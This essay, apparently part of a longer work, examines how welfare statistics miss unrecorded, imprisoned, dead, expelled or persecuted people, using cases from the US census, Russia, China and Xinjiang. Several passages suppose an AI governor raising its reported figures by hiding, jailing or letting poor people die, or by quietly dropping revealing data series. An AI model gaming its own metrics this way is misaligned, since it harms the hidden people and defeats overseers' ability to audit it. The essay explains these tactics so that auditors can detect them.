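Suppose the 10,000 people who score 10 in outcome B live in camps that no surveyor visits and appear in no records. The AI governor's figures would then show 990,000 people who all score 55. The mean, median and minimum would each be 55, the Gini coefficient would be zero, and nobody would be below a floor of 20. Maximin, which ranks B last when the records are complete, would now rank it first, ahead of C (everyone at 52) and A (everyone at 50). Some of these measures would show a tie, but none would rank B below A or C. Breaking the figures down by group wouldn't help, because the table would have no row for the unrecorded people.

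### How much the missing could change

Someone who knows only that 1% of the people are missing can still work out limits on the true figures. Write $u$ for the missing share and $\bar{s}_r$ for the average of the recorded scores. Every missing person must score between 0 and 100, so the true mean satisfies

$$(1-u)\,\bar{s}_r \;\le\; \bar{s} \;\le\; (1-u)\,\bar{s}_r + 100u$$

The same reasoning gives limits for other measures.

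| Measure | Recorded in B | Possible range with 1% missing | Actual value in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55 | 54.45 to 55.45 | 54.55 |
| Median | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Gini | 0 | 0 to 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Average of the worst-off tenth | 55 | 49.5 to 55 | 50.5 |
| People below 20 | 0 | 0 to 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minimum | 55 | 0 to 55 | 10 |

The missing people hardly affect the average, whatever has happened to them. Even if 5% of the country were missing and all of them scored zero, B's mean would still be higher than C's. But the minimum could be almost anything. So could Atkinson's equivalent score once inequality aversion reaches 1, since a single zero makes it zero. The headcount below the floor is more reliable than either, because 10,000 missing people can add at most 10,000 to it, which gives an official a limit to act on.

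Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification, and Charles Manski has developed it since 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) retells his original example. Researchers interview homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. Suppose they find 600 out of 1,000, and 300 of those have a home. The true share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the missing 400 have a home, to 70%, if all of them do.

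Molinari also gives limits for percentiles, which show how far up the distribution the missing data makes scores uncertain. With 1% of people missing in B, the score at the second percentile is still exactly 55, but the score at the first percentile could be as low as 0.

Interviewing more people doesn't narrow these ranges. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a bigger sample reduces a survey's random error but adds missing answers along with the new ones. Even if a governor replaced a survey of 1,000 people with a census of everyone it could find, the minimum would still be somewhere between 0 and 55. To narrow that range, it would have to reach some of the people in the camps.

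Researchers often avoid reporting a range by assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that whether someone is missing is unrelated to how they are doing. They fill each gap with answers from people whose recorded characteristics are similar. In B, this would give everyone in the camps a score of 55. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It seems especially unsuitable for judging a government, because the neglect that makes people poor often keeps surveyors away too.

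One complaint about worst-case ranges is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar calculation in 1954 and later played it down for that reason. The complaint is reasonable, since if 40% of the people in a sample don't answer, the range for a mean on a 100-point scale is 40 points wide. Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If the missing people in B are no better off on average than everyone else, the mean must be between 54.45 and 55. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used assumptions of intermediate strength to put upper and lower limits on poverty rates in ten European countries. But an assumption about the missing group's average barely narrows the range for the minimum.

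The governor still has to choose, and Manski favours minimising the largest possible regret, which is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available. Suppose the governor cares only about the minimum, and the records for C are complete. Choosing B could be as much as 52 points worse than choosing C, while choosing C could be at most 3 points worse than choosing B, so the governor should choose C. If 1% of people were missing from the records for C as well, the largest possible regrets would be 52 points for B and 55 for C, and the governor should choose B. The choice therefore depends on which policy has the better records. That is a strange basis for choosing a policy, so there is good reason to improve the records.

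### Who surveyors don't reach

Much of the data on people in poorer countries comes from household surveys. *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (Carr-Hill, 2013) lists the groups that these surveys omit by design: homeless people, people in institutions such as prisons and refugee camps, and nomads. In practice, the surveys also under-represent people in slums, in unstable households, and in areas that interviewers consider dangerous. Carr-Hill estimates that the surveys miss 250 million people worldwide. He remarks elsewhere that it would be hard to find a better practical definition of the poorest of the poor than this list.

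People are often missing from the data for mundane reasons. Surveys usually draw their samples from the last census, so they can't include anyone the census missed. In many developing countries the census takers are police or other officials who check identity cards, so they are likely to miss people without papers. Rich households leave out their servants. Slum residents who live there illegally have reason to distrust interviewers.

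Sometimes the exclusion is deliberate. In Myanmar's 2014 census, enumerators in Rakhine State asked people their ethnicity and left without completing the form if the answer was "Rohingya", the name of a mostly stateless Muslim minority. The census office estimated that it missed about 1.09 million people there, or 2% of the country's population.

Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals*, which focuses on Central Asia, gives a higher worldwide estimate of 300 to 350 million and shows how he calculated it. The figures below are in millions.

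| Group | Low | High | How he got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slum residents | 82.8 | 175.6 | Assumes surveys miss one in ten, or one in five |
| Refugees, displaced and stateless people | 36.5 | 73.0 | Official count, then doubled for the unregistered |
| Nomads | 21.8 | 43.5 | One in ten, or one in five, of 217.5 million |
| Hospital patients | 20.0 | 20.0 | Number of hospital beds |
| Prisoners | 10.0 | 10.0 | World prison population |
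| Total | 171.1 | 322.1 | |

He then raised the range to allow for people in unstable households and dangerous areas, whose numbers nobody knows.

This is a rough calculation. About two-thirds of the total depends on assuming that surveys miss between one in ten and one in five slum residents and nomads. Carr-Hill based that assumption on informal conversations with census officials and on the difficulty of seeing slum homes in satellite images. Estimates of the world's nomads run from 22.7 million to 217.5 million, and he used the highest, which comes partly from counts of livestock. The total also includes hospital patients, many of whom have a home that a survey could visit. The high figure for slums should be twice the low one, or 165.6 million, which would bring the total down to about 312 million. "Hundreds of millions" is probably right, but it would be unwise to rely on anything more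 exact.

What the estimate shows well is how much the comparison group matters. Carr-Hill's missing people are about 5% of the world's population, which he says might be acceptable. If they all belong to the poorest fifth, they are nearly a quarter of it, which he calls scandalous. (Some prisoners and refugees don't belong there, so the true share is presumably a bit lower.)

A country can also get its population total right while undercounting particular groups. After the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau ran a follow-up survey and found that the national total was almost exact because undercounts and overcounts largely cancelled out. The census had undercounted Hispanic people by about 5% and American Indians on reservations by 5.6%, and it had overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.6%.

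### The dispute over rural people on population maps

Planners who lack good local figures often use gridded population maps. These divide the world into small squares and spread census totals across them, usually with the help of satellite images. A planner might use one to decide how much medicine a district needs. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) reported that five widely used maps undercounted rural people by 53% to 84%.

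The researchers tested the population maps against counts of people resettled for dams. When a country builds a large dam, the authorities normally survey the people they have to move. For 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, the researchers added up the people each map had placed inside the reservoir's outline five to nine years before the dam was finished. They raised the results by 23%, because the outlines were smaller than the real reservoirs, and compared them with the reported number of people resettled. The most accurate map, from the WorldPop group at the University of Southampton, was 53% too low. GHS-POP, from the European Commission, was 84% too low.

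Press coverage soon suggested that the world might have billions more people than anyone thought. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Billions uncounted* that the result, taken literally, would mean 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. They think timing partly explains the result. At the Brombachsee in Germany, the project took nearly 30 years, and the state bought up the settlements early on. A map from the project's last decade would correctly have shown few people there, but the resettlement figure would still have included those who had left.

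Koebe and colleagues also point out that 203 of the 307 areas are in China. Without them, the error for one map shrinks from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's grows from 53% to 71%, so the ranking of the maps isn't reliable. Their complaint that percentages make an error of a few people look enormous, as at a German reservoir where only 13 people lived, is weaker. It undermines the German figure, but the headline percentages are calculated from totals across all the areas, so reservoirs with so few people barely affect them.

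The most convincing explanation comes from Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, in their *Reply to* the dam study. They argue that the study counted people as missing when the maps had only misplaced them. The maps treat lakes and rivers as fixed, so they put no one where a reservoir is now, even in a map of a year before it existed. The villagers are still in the census total, but the map places them in nearby squares. According to WorldPop, the differences between the maps largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs, and such misplacement affects only 1.2% to 1.9% of the world's rural population. Some of the people who wrote the reply also make the maps, so they aren't neutral, but their explanation fits how the maps work.

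On 24 November 2026, the Finnish team qualified its findings in a note added to Aalto University's press release for the original paper, *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*. The team wrote that the study does not quantify the effect on the world total, and that people who are not mapped in the right place may still have been counted.

So the world probably doesn't have a billion uncounted villagers. But the critics' explanation reveals another problem for anyone checking on a government. WorldPop says the maps follow the growth of buildings but handle settlements that have been destroyed or flooded poorly. If a governor flooded a valley to generate power for cities, a map made afterwards could show that nobody had ever lived there.

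### The surveys that lost their funding

Even people whom surveyors can reach disappear from the figures when the surveys stop. The Demographic and Health Surveys programme had carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. American aid cuts halted it in early 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled its contract, worth about $237 million over five years. Abdel Ghany (2026), in written evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, reports that the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including some already in progress for 25 countries. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, interviewers in Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo had already collected their data, but nobody had finished the analysis.

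The loss mainly affects women and children in the poorest countries. For 24 countries, the Demographic and Health Surveys were the only source for the United Nations' estimates of deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the surveys supplied 16% of the UN's data on deaths of children under five overall, but 57% for the least developed countries. For adult deaths, the shares were 9% and 48%.

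Some harms are especially hard to measure without these surveys. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, found that since 2015 the surveys had provided 70% of the data points for the UN's indicator on sexual violence and more than half of those on female genital mutilation. Satellites can't detect these harms, and victims often don't report them to a clinic or the police. A trained interviewer talking to a woman in private is much more likely to find out.

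The programme has partly returned. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave $39 million to keep it going until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. By May 2026, according to PRB, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had come out in six months. But the emergency money pays for completing interrupted work in fewer than 15 priority countries, as Abdel Ghany notes, and the programme has stopped training local statisticians. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reports that ICF, the company running the surveys, has paused the revision of the main questionnaire. Some governments that used to take part are no longer in touch and may not know that the programme still exists. ICF is also developing AI tools to process the data and draft reports, which could make surveys cheaper, although interviewers would still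 have to visit thousands of homes.

When a survey ends, international agencies can fill the gap with estimates modeled from older surveys and data from other countries, so a published chart of maternal deaths may continue smoothly for years after the last interview. An AI governor could do the same without falsifying anything. The Demographic and Health Surveys cost about $47 million a year, less than 0.1% of the American aid budget, so cutting them looked like a small saving.

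### Prisoners

Surveyors miss some people, but a governor can also remove people from the count. Suppose household surveys in B covered everyone except prisoners, and the governor imprisoned the 10,000 people with the lowest scores. The recorded mean would rise from 54.55 to 55 and the recorded minimum from 10 to 55, even if prison reduced every inmate's score to zero.

A drawback of measures that focus on the worst-off is that they reward hiding people more than averages do. Hiding the same people gains 45 points for a governor trying to raise the minimum, but less than half a point for one trying to raise the mean. A government that publishes the minimum should therefore also have to publish how many people it left out.

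Something like this happened in the United States, apparently without anyone planning it. Many federal surveys, including the monthly one behind the official employment figures, leave out people in prisons and jails. That mattered little when few people were incarcerated, but the number of inmates grew fivefold in 35 years, to 2.3 million. The sociologist Becky Pettit recalculated several statistics with inmates included, and Scholars Strategy Network's *How U.S. Social Indicators are Skewed* gives her results.

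In 2008 the official survey, which left out inmates, put the share of young black men who had dropped out of high school at 13.5%. With inmates included, it was 19%. The correction is plausible, because about one in nine of these men was incarcerated, and the two rates are consistent if about 63% of the inmates had dropped out. Even without data on the inmates' schooling, Manski's method would have shown that the true rate was between 12% and 23%.

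The error also changed the trend. In the official figures, the gap between black and white Americans in finishing high school had narrowed over several decades, but in Pettit's figures it had stayed at about 11 percentage points since the early 1990s. Rising imprisonment had removed so many dropouts from the survey that black men's schooling seemed to be catching up. Young black dropouts also appeared to be voting in growing numbers, but with inmates included, their turnout was 20.4% in 2008, almost the same as the 20.7% of 1980.

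The distortion was greater for employment. In a 2010 report for the Pew Charitable Trusts, Pettit and the sociologist Bruce Western found that 37% of young black men without a high school diploma were behind bars and only 26% had jobs. A household survey covers only the 63% who were free, so a minister relying on one would think that about 41% of these men (26 out of 63) had jobs.

These numbers are old, and the imprisonment rate of black Americans has fallen a good deal since, so the gap is probably smaller now. Pettit could make the correction only because the government ran separate surveys of inmates. An outsider checking an AI governor might not have a second survey to add.

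### Deaths

People who die drop out of the figures permanently. With complete records and a floor of 20, B has 10,000 people in poverty. If 4,000 of them starve, the poverty rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the mean rises from 54.55 to 54.73. Economists use the term "mortality paradox" for the way poverty appears to fall when more poor people die.

Poor people also go missing from the data without a famine, because they tend to die younger. In 2016 the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that, at age 40, the richest 1% of American men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%. Many poor men die before 80, which lowers the poverty rate among 80-year-olds. In a famine the distortion can be much larger. A survey of the Faridpur villages after the Bengal famine would have found far fewer poor labourers than two years earlier, because so many of their families were gone.

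Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee proposed a correction in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (2007). They set a normal length of life and continue to count anyone who dies before reaching it, with a hypothetical income for the missing years. If the 4,000 who starved keep their old score of 10, the poverty rate stays at 1%. The government no longer gets credit for their deaths, but it isn't penalised for them either, because a dead person counts the same as a living one at 10. The poverty rate also wouldn't change if the governor killed 4,000 people who had been at 55.

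Mathieu Lefebvre, Pierre Pestieau and Gregory Ponthière examined when such hypothetical incomes remove the distortion in *Measuring Poverty without the Mortality Paradox* (2013). They also suggested a harsher version, which assigns to the missing years the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. This income is normally very low, so an early death counts as severe poverty whoever dies. Suppose it corresponds to 2 on the 100-point scale. If 4,000 poor people die, the total shortfall from the floor of 20 rises from 100,000 points to 132,000. If 4,000 people who score 55 die instead, the number of poor rises from 10,000 to 14,000.

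The harsher version seems better for judging a governor, because it treats killing people as a failure rather than a neutral event. But somebody has to decide what income makes life barely worth living and how long a normal life is. The answers will be controversial, and a low enough income figure could let deaths dominate the index. Both corrections also require a record of who died and how poor they were, and in much of Africa most deaths go unregistered.

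### Expulsions

Expelling people has the same effect on the averages as imprisoning them. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index, which covers health, schooling, living standards, community life and how people feel, rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.781 in 2022. In the early 1990s, more than 100,000 Nepali-speaking people from southern Bhutan, about a sixth of the population, ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. The refugees and human rights groups describe a mass expulsion, while the government has maintained that many were illegal immigrants or left by choice. Either way, the happiness surveys interview people who live in Bhutan, so the index never included the refugees' answers.

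Researchers running clinical trials normally analyse everyone who joined, including patients who later dropped out, because otherwise a drug that drove the sickest patients away would look effective. The same rule would help in judging a governor. It would mean listing the country's residents when the governor takes over and reporting on all of them every year, including those in prison, abroad or dead. Anyone who can't be found is counted in the missing share $u$, and the minimum is published with the range that $u$ implies.

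A list of names from the previous government's records would still leave out anyone whom that government had refused to record. From August 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh to escape attacks by the army. The 2014 census had included a rough estimate for the Rohingya in its national total, but its forms did not list most of their names, so checking the listed names three years later would not have shown that they were gone.

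## Dissenters and persecuted groups

Even complete records would not reveal every kind of mistreatment, because persecuted people aren't always poor or ill. Suppose a newspaper editor in outcome B is one of the 990,000 people who score 55. The governor closes her paper, bans her from publishing and warns her friends to stay away, but leaves her savings and medical care alone. If the wellbeing score measures only income and health, she still scores 55, which is 45 points above the 10,000 worst-off people. The minimum, the number of people below a floor of 20 and the average of the worst-off tenth therefore all stay the same.

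Persecuted dissidents sometimes rank above average on material measures. In 1980 the Soviet government banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky, where he lived in a four-room flat with a policeman at the door. He would have ranked well above the average Soviet citizen in living space.

### Correcting the score or counting the cases

Welfarists, who hold that wellbeing is the only thing that matters in itself, can reply that the editor's score was wrong because it left out her fear, the loss of work she cared about, and the loss of her friends' company. They can also ask why anyone should object to a violation that made nobody's life worse in any respect.

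That seems right, but even a correct score wouldn't put the dissenter at the bottom. If persecution lowers her score by 15 points to 40, the minimum is still 10. Leximin would even require the governor to silence her if doing so somehow raised the people at 10 by a hundredth of a point.

In 1979 Amartya Sen gave an example that challenges every rule based only on welfare scores. One man is hungry and has a score of 4, while another eats very well and has 10. If the government makes the second man share his food, the scores become 7 and 8. If the hungry man is a sadist and the government instead lets him torture the other, he enjoys it so much that the scores are again 7 and 8. The sum, maximin and leximin all rank the torture equal to the shared meal, and both above doing nothing.

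A welfarist could refuse to count sadistic pleasure, but that brings in a moral judgment from outside the scores. They could also answer that torture lowers its victim's score by far more than 2 points. This is surely true of most real torture, but it makes the objection depend on the scores.

The rival view is that violating someone's rights is a different kind of wrong from leaving them badly off. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. An evaluator who takes this view would list each case with the person's name, the date, the law used and what happened next, and would not divide the total by the population. If forty journalists were in prison, the governor would have to answer for all forty cases, whatever the country's population.

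A governor told to minimise the number of rights violations might jail one innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise attack two. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. A count of violations is therefore better used to find cases to investigate than as a target. The count also depends on definitions, since a government can convict its critics of tax fraud and report that it has no political prisoners.

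An auditor doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute. Welfarists also need the list, because it is evidence of losses that income and health figures leave out. The two sides disagree about whether large enough benefits to others could ever justify a case on the list.

### When people get used to deprivation

A governor could also ask people how satisfied they are. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster explained in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why their answers can mislead. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink in this way to fit what a person can get. This happens without the person noticing, unlike a monk's deliberate training to want less. A measure based only on satisfaction would therefore not count it as a loss when people are denied something they have stopped wanting in this way.

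Sen applied the idea to poverty, using a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were if anything more deprived. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water and didn't think of their condition as unhealthy. After a government programme informed them about it, they began demanding water, electricity and a health visitor. They had become less satisfied, although their prospects had if anything improved.

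Adaptation also makes a harmed group harder to find. Suppose the 10,000 people at 10 in B get used to two-thirds of the gap between themselves and everyone else, and therefore report 40 instead of 10. A survey then shows a gap of 15 points instead of 45, and detecting it takes about nine times as many respondents from the group.

But a theory that lets officials discount people's contentment could let them discount anything people say. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued that outsiders often mistake a choice made under constraint for a sign of impaired judgment. Women in a strict religious community may know exactly what they give up by veiling and what they would lose by stopping. Outsiders can also misjudge how bad a life is. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which most observers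 would not have guessed.

Nussbaum replies that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free not to use them. A person with enough food may still choose to fast. On this view, suspecting that someone's preferences are adaptive can justify offering them a new option and then asking them again, but not forcing the option on them. This is a good answer for most purposes, and it suggests that a survey should give little weight to contentment among people who have few options but take their complaints seriously. The danger remains that a governor will trust its own prediction of what people would want over what they say, and those people would have no obvious way to prove it wrong.

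### When people hide what they think

The editor may tell a pollster she is satisfied even if she has not adapted. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want because of social or political pressure. She knows what she thinks, so a safer way of asking might reveal it.

Kuran showed how false support can sustain itself. Suppose each of ten people will oppose the government openly only once a certain share of the ten already does, and their thresholds are

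$$0,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100\%$$

The first person protests alone. Open opposition is then 10%, which is too low for anyone else to join, so a poll shows 90% support. If one of the two people with a 20% threshold were slightly braver, with a threshold of 10%, that person would join too. The other person at 20% would follow, then the one at 30%, and so on until 90% were in open opposition. The two societies differ only in one person's threshold, and an approval rating taken beforehand would not have distinguished them.

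Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give four conditions for biased survey answers. Respondents must have a person or organisation in mind, believe it can learn their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect some bad consequence for giving another. An AI governor that ran the surveys, the police and the clinics could easily meet all four, and its intentions would matter less than what people believed about it.

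### How a list experiment works

A list experiment tries to hide each person's answer, even from the interviewer. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three items, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents in both groups say how many items they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

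In January 2015 researchers in Russia used a list of three politicians and asked how many of them people supported. The average was 1.11. In the group whose list also included Vladimir Putin, it was 1.92. The estimate is

$$1.92 - 1.11 = 0.81$$

or 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly.

Anyone who answers "none" to the longer list still reveals that they don't support Putin, so the method gives the least protection to people who dislike every politician on it. Researchers try to choose items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them.

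The larger cost is precision. Only half the sample sees the sensitive item, and the other items add noise. With two groups of equal size, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi) + 4V + 4C}{n-1}}$$

where $\pi$ is the true share who agree with the sensitive item and $n$ is the number of respondents. $V$ is the variance of the count of harmless items, and $C$ is the covariance between that count and people's true answers on the sensitive one. Blair and colleagues found average values of 0.75 for $V$ and 0.025 for $C$ in past studies. If half the population agrees, a survey of 2,000 people then has a standard error of 4.1 points, against 1.1 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 28,000 people.

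For small groups this is hopeless. The table applies the same formula to the members of a minority within that survey.

| Group's share of the population | Members in the survey | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | ±8 points |
| 10% | 200 | ±25 points |
| 1% | 20 | ±82 points |

Researchers would need nearly 1,300 members of the group to reduce the margin to 10 points. If the group makes up 1% of the population, an ordinary national survey would need about 129,000 participants to include that many.

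A list experiment can still be worthwhile for estimating support across a whole country. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives corrected figures from 21 studies, in which people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points on average. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment gives a more accurate estimate than a direct question once the direct question's bias exceeds 3.9 points.

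### The case of Putin's popularity

In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used their 2015 experiments to estimate Putin's support at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. Other researchers often cited this as evidence that Russian polls were reliable.

The same team repeated the work from 2020 to 2022, when the state had become more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lists now gave much lower figures than the direct questions. But the team had also run placebo lists about politicians whom Russians had little reason to fear discussing, such as Fidel Castro and the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

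| | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

A fifth of Russians were probably not pretending to like Castro. Frye and colleagues think that people undercount when a list gets longer, a fault known as artificial deflation. When they replaced the politicians with everyday statements, such as one about reading newspapers, the gap in June 2022 grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. They tentatively conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. Without the placebo lists, they might have concluded that much of his support was fake.

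List experiments and direct questions gave similar estimates of support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2021, mostly around 20%. If list experiments understate support for every politician, he was more popular than he appeared. But the error may vary from one politician to the next, in which case we can't use these experiments to measure how popular any of them was.

A list experiment can't measure the views of people who won't speak to pollsters. In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, Yudin (2024) describes one of the main complaints about political polling in Russia, that dissatisfied people refuse to take part. In the surveys of 2020 to 2022, between 43% and 54% of the people approached cooperated. Frye and colleagues found no systematic change in how many respondents skipped the question about Putin, but that is little evidence about people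 who refused the whole interview.

### List experiments in China

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. They compared answers to direct questions with answers to lists of statements, where respondents reported only how many statements they agreed with, not which ones. When asked directly in June, 94% supported the country's leader, Xi Jinping. On the lists, support was between 65% and 70%. The share who thought China's system of government was best was more than 85% when asked directly and just over half on the lists. Nearly 40% indicated on the lists that fear of repression kept them from protesting. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave that reason.

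When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiment, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. Ordinary approval ratings broken down by ethnicity would therefore have suggested that minorities were more content than the Han.

This evidence is only suggestive. Minorities are about 9% of China's population, so if a wave included them in that proportion, the formula above gives a margin of error of about 27 points either way for their support. The gap did appear in both waves. But the figure pools all minorities, so it can't show what Uyghurs or Tibetans in particular think.

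Artificial deflation could also account for part of the overall drop. The Chinese lists used statements, the format that produced the largest placebo gaps in Russia. But the Russian interviews were face to face, and Frye and colleagues cite an online experiment that had the opposite error. The researchers in China argue that true support may be even lower than their estimates, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either.

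Results from other experiments vary. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel lists estimates of trust or support at the national level from 62% to about 90%. In *Making the List*, Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang found overreporting but still put support for the central government at 77%. Majority support therefore looks genuine, though smaller than official enthusiasm implies. But it is very weak evidence of how the government treats a group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

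### Xinjiang

China's development figures kept improving during these years. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Trends Table* (2025) shows the country's HDI rising from 0.750 in 2015 to 0.786 in 2020 and 0.797 in 2023. China moved up 16 places in the ranking. *UN report shows China's great progress* (Zhou, 2024), in the state-run *China Daily*, quotes the Foreign Ministry crediting an earlier set of these figures to the country's "people-centered development philosophy".

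Over the same period, the authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, a north-western region of 26 million people. The UN human rights office began an assessment after receiving serious allegations starting in late 2017 (OHCHR 2022). According to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, the High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, asked for unrestricted access in September 2018 and had no progress to report three years later. Her staff relied on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the detention facilities.

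The UN human rights office interviewed forty people, most of whom had left Xinjiang. They were not a random sample, so the interviews couldn't show how common each abuse was, but their accounts were consistent with the documents and official statistics. The office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It also found allegations of patterns of torture or ill-treatment credible, a judgment reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022).

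Some of the strongest evidence came from China's own figures. Xinjiang's birth rate fell 49% between 2017 and 2019, from 15.88 to 8.14 per thousand people, while the national rate fell by about a sixth. In 2018 doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The region's courts sentenced more than 230,000 people in 2017 and 2018. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, calculated that sentences of over five years rose from about 11% of the total before 2017 to 87% in 2017. The sentencing figures leave out people held without trial in what the government called vocational training centres.

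Almost none of this would lower an HDI, partly because Uyghurs are only about 0.8% of China's population. If their life expectancy had fallen by ten years, the national average would have fallen by about one month. The index also has no component for liberty, and some abuses can raise it. Forced work adds to recorded income, and with 7.7 fewer births per thousand people, the same regional income comes to nearly 0.8% more per head after a year.

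A breakdown by place doesn't solve the problem. *Research on the Evaluation and Spatial Characteristics of China’s Provincial Socioeconomic Development* reports that Xinjiang's HDI rose between 2011 and 2020, though more slowly than most provinces'. Gong, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Monitoring China’s Human Development*, a joint project with UNDP, calculate the index for 335 cities and prefectures. Their 2020 figures are 0.703 for Kashgar and 0.676 for Hotan, two prefectures where most people are Uyghur. Both are well below the national figure, but Dingxi, a poor and overwhelmingly Han area of Gansu province, is lower still at 0.663, so a search for persecuted people that began with the lowest scores would reach Dingxi before Hotan.

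The inputs make local harm even harder to notice. Gong and colleagues assume that every child attends the first nine years of school, and they assign each prefecture its province's university enrolment rate. If young people in Hotan had stopped going to university, the prefecture's score would have reflected only the resulting change in Xinjiang's average. Most of the life expectancy figures for 2020 came from local governments' plans.

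The Chinese government rejects the UN assessment. In a reply of more than 100 pages, it said the office had relied on disinformation from hostile forces and ignored a real terrorist threat. Attackers killed dozens of people at a market in Ürümqi and a railway station in Kunming in 2014, and the government says its measures have prevented any attack in Xinjiang since late 2016. It described the centres as lawful schools for people influenced by extremism, and said all trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. It attributed the fall in births to later marriage, better education, less religious extremism and equal enforcement of family planning rules. It also pointed out that the Uyghur population grew by 16% between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, much faster than the Han population.

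The attacks were real. Stricter enforcement of birth limits probably does explain much of the drop in births, but that is hardly a defence if officials enforced the limits through coerced sterilisation, as the UN office found credible indications they had. The population figure doesn't rebut the charge either, because it covers a decade that was mostly over before the birth rate fell. The argument about schools also illustrates the danger of overriding what people say. The government judged that extremism had distorted people's beliefs and detained them to correct those beliefs.

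Some of the revealing figures then stopped appearing. According to Human Rights Watch, Xinjiang did not release its sentencing totals for 2019. Researchers also reported that newer editions of the regional statistical yearbook left out local and ethnic population breakdowns that older editions had included. The HDI kept being published because it had never used those numbers. An auditor of an AI governor could list every data series the governor publishes and treat a cancelled series as seriously as a sudden jump in sterilisations.

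## How AI systems treat minorities when they pool preferences or share out resources

Statistics describe what a government has already done, but an AI governor's training could make it inclined to neglect a minority before it had made any decisions. Developers already combine many people's wishes when they train chat models, and researchers have tested how such models share out work. Nobody has tried this with a real country, so the evidence comes from theorems, simulations and small experiments.

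### Pooling choices into one score

Companies train chat models partly by RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company then fits a reward model, which gives each answer $x$ a score $r(x)$, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other:

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

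Finally, the company adjusts the chat model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

This formula treats all the choices as if one person had made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain all the comparisons. Real annotators disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score.

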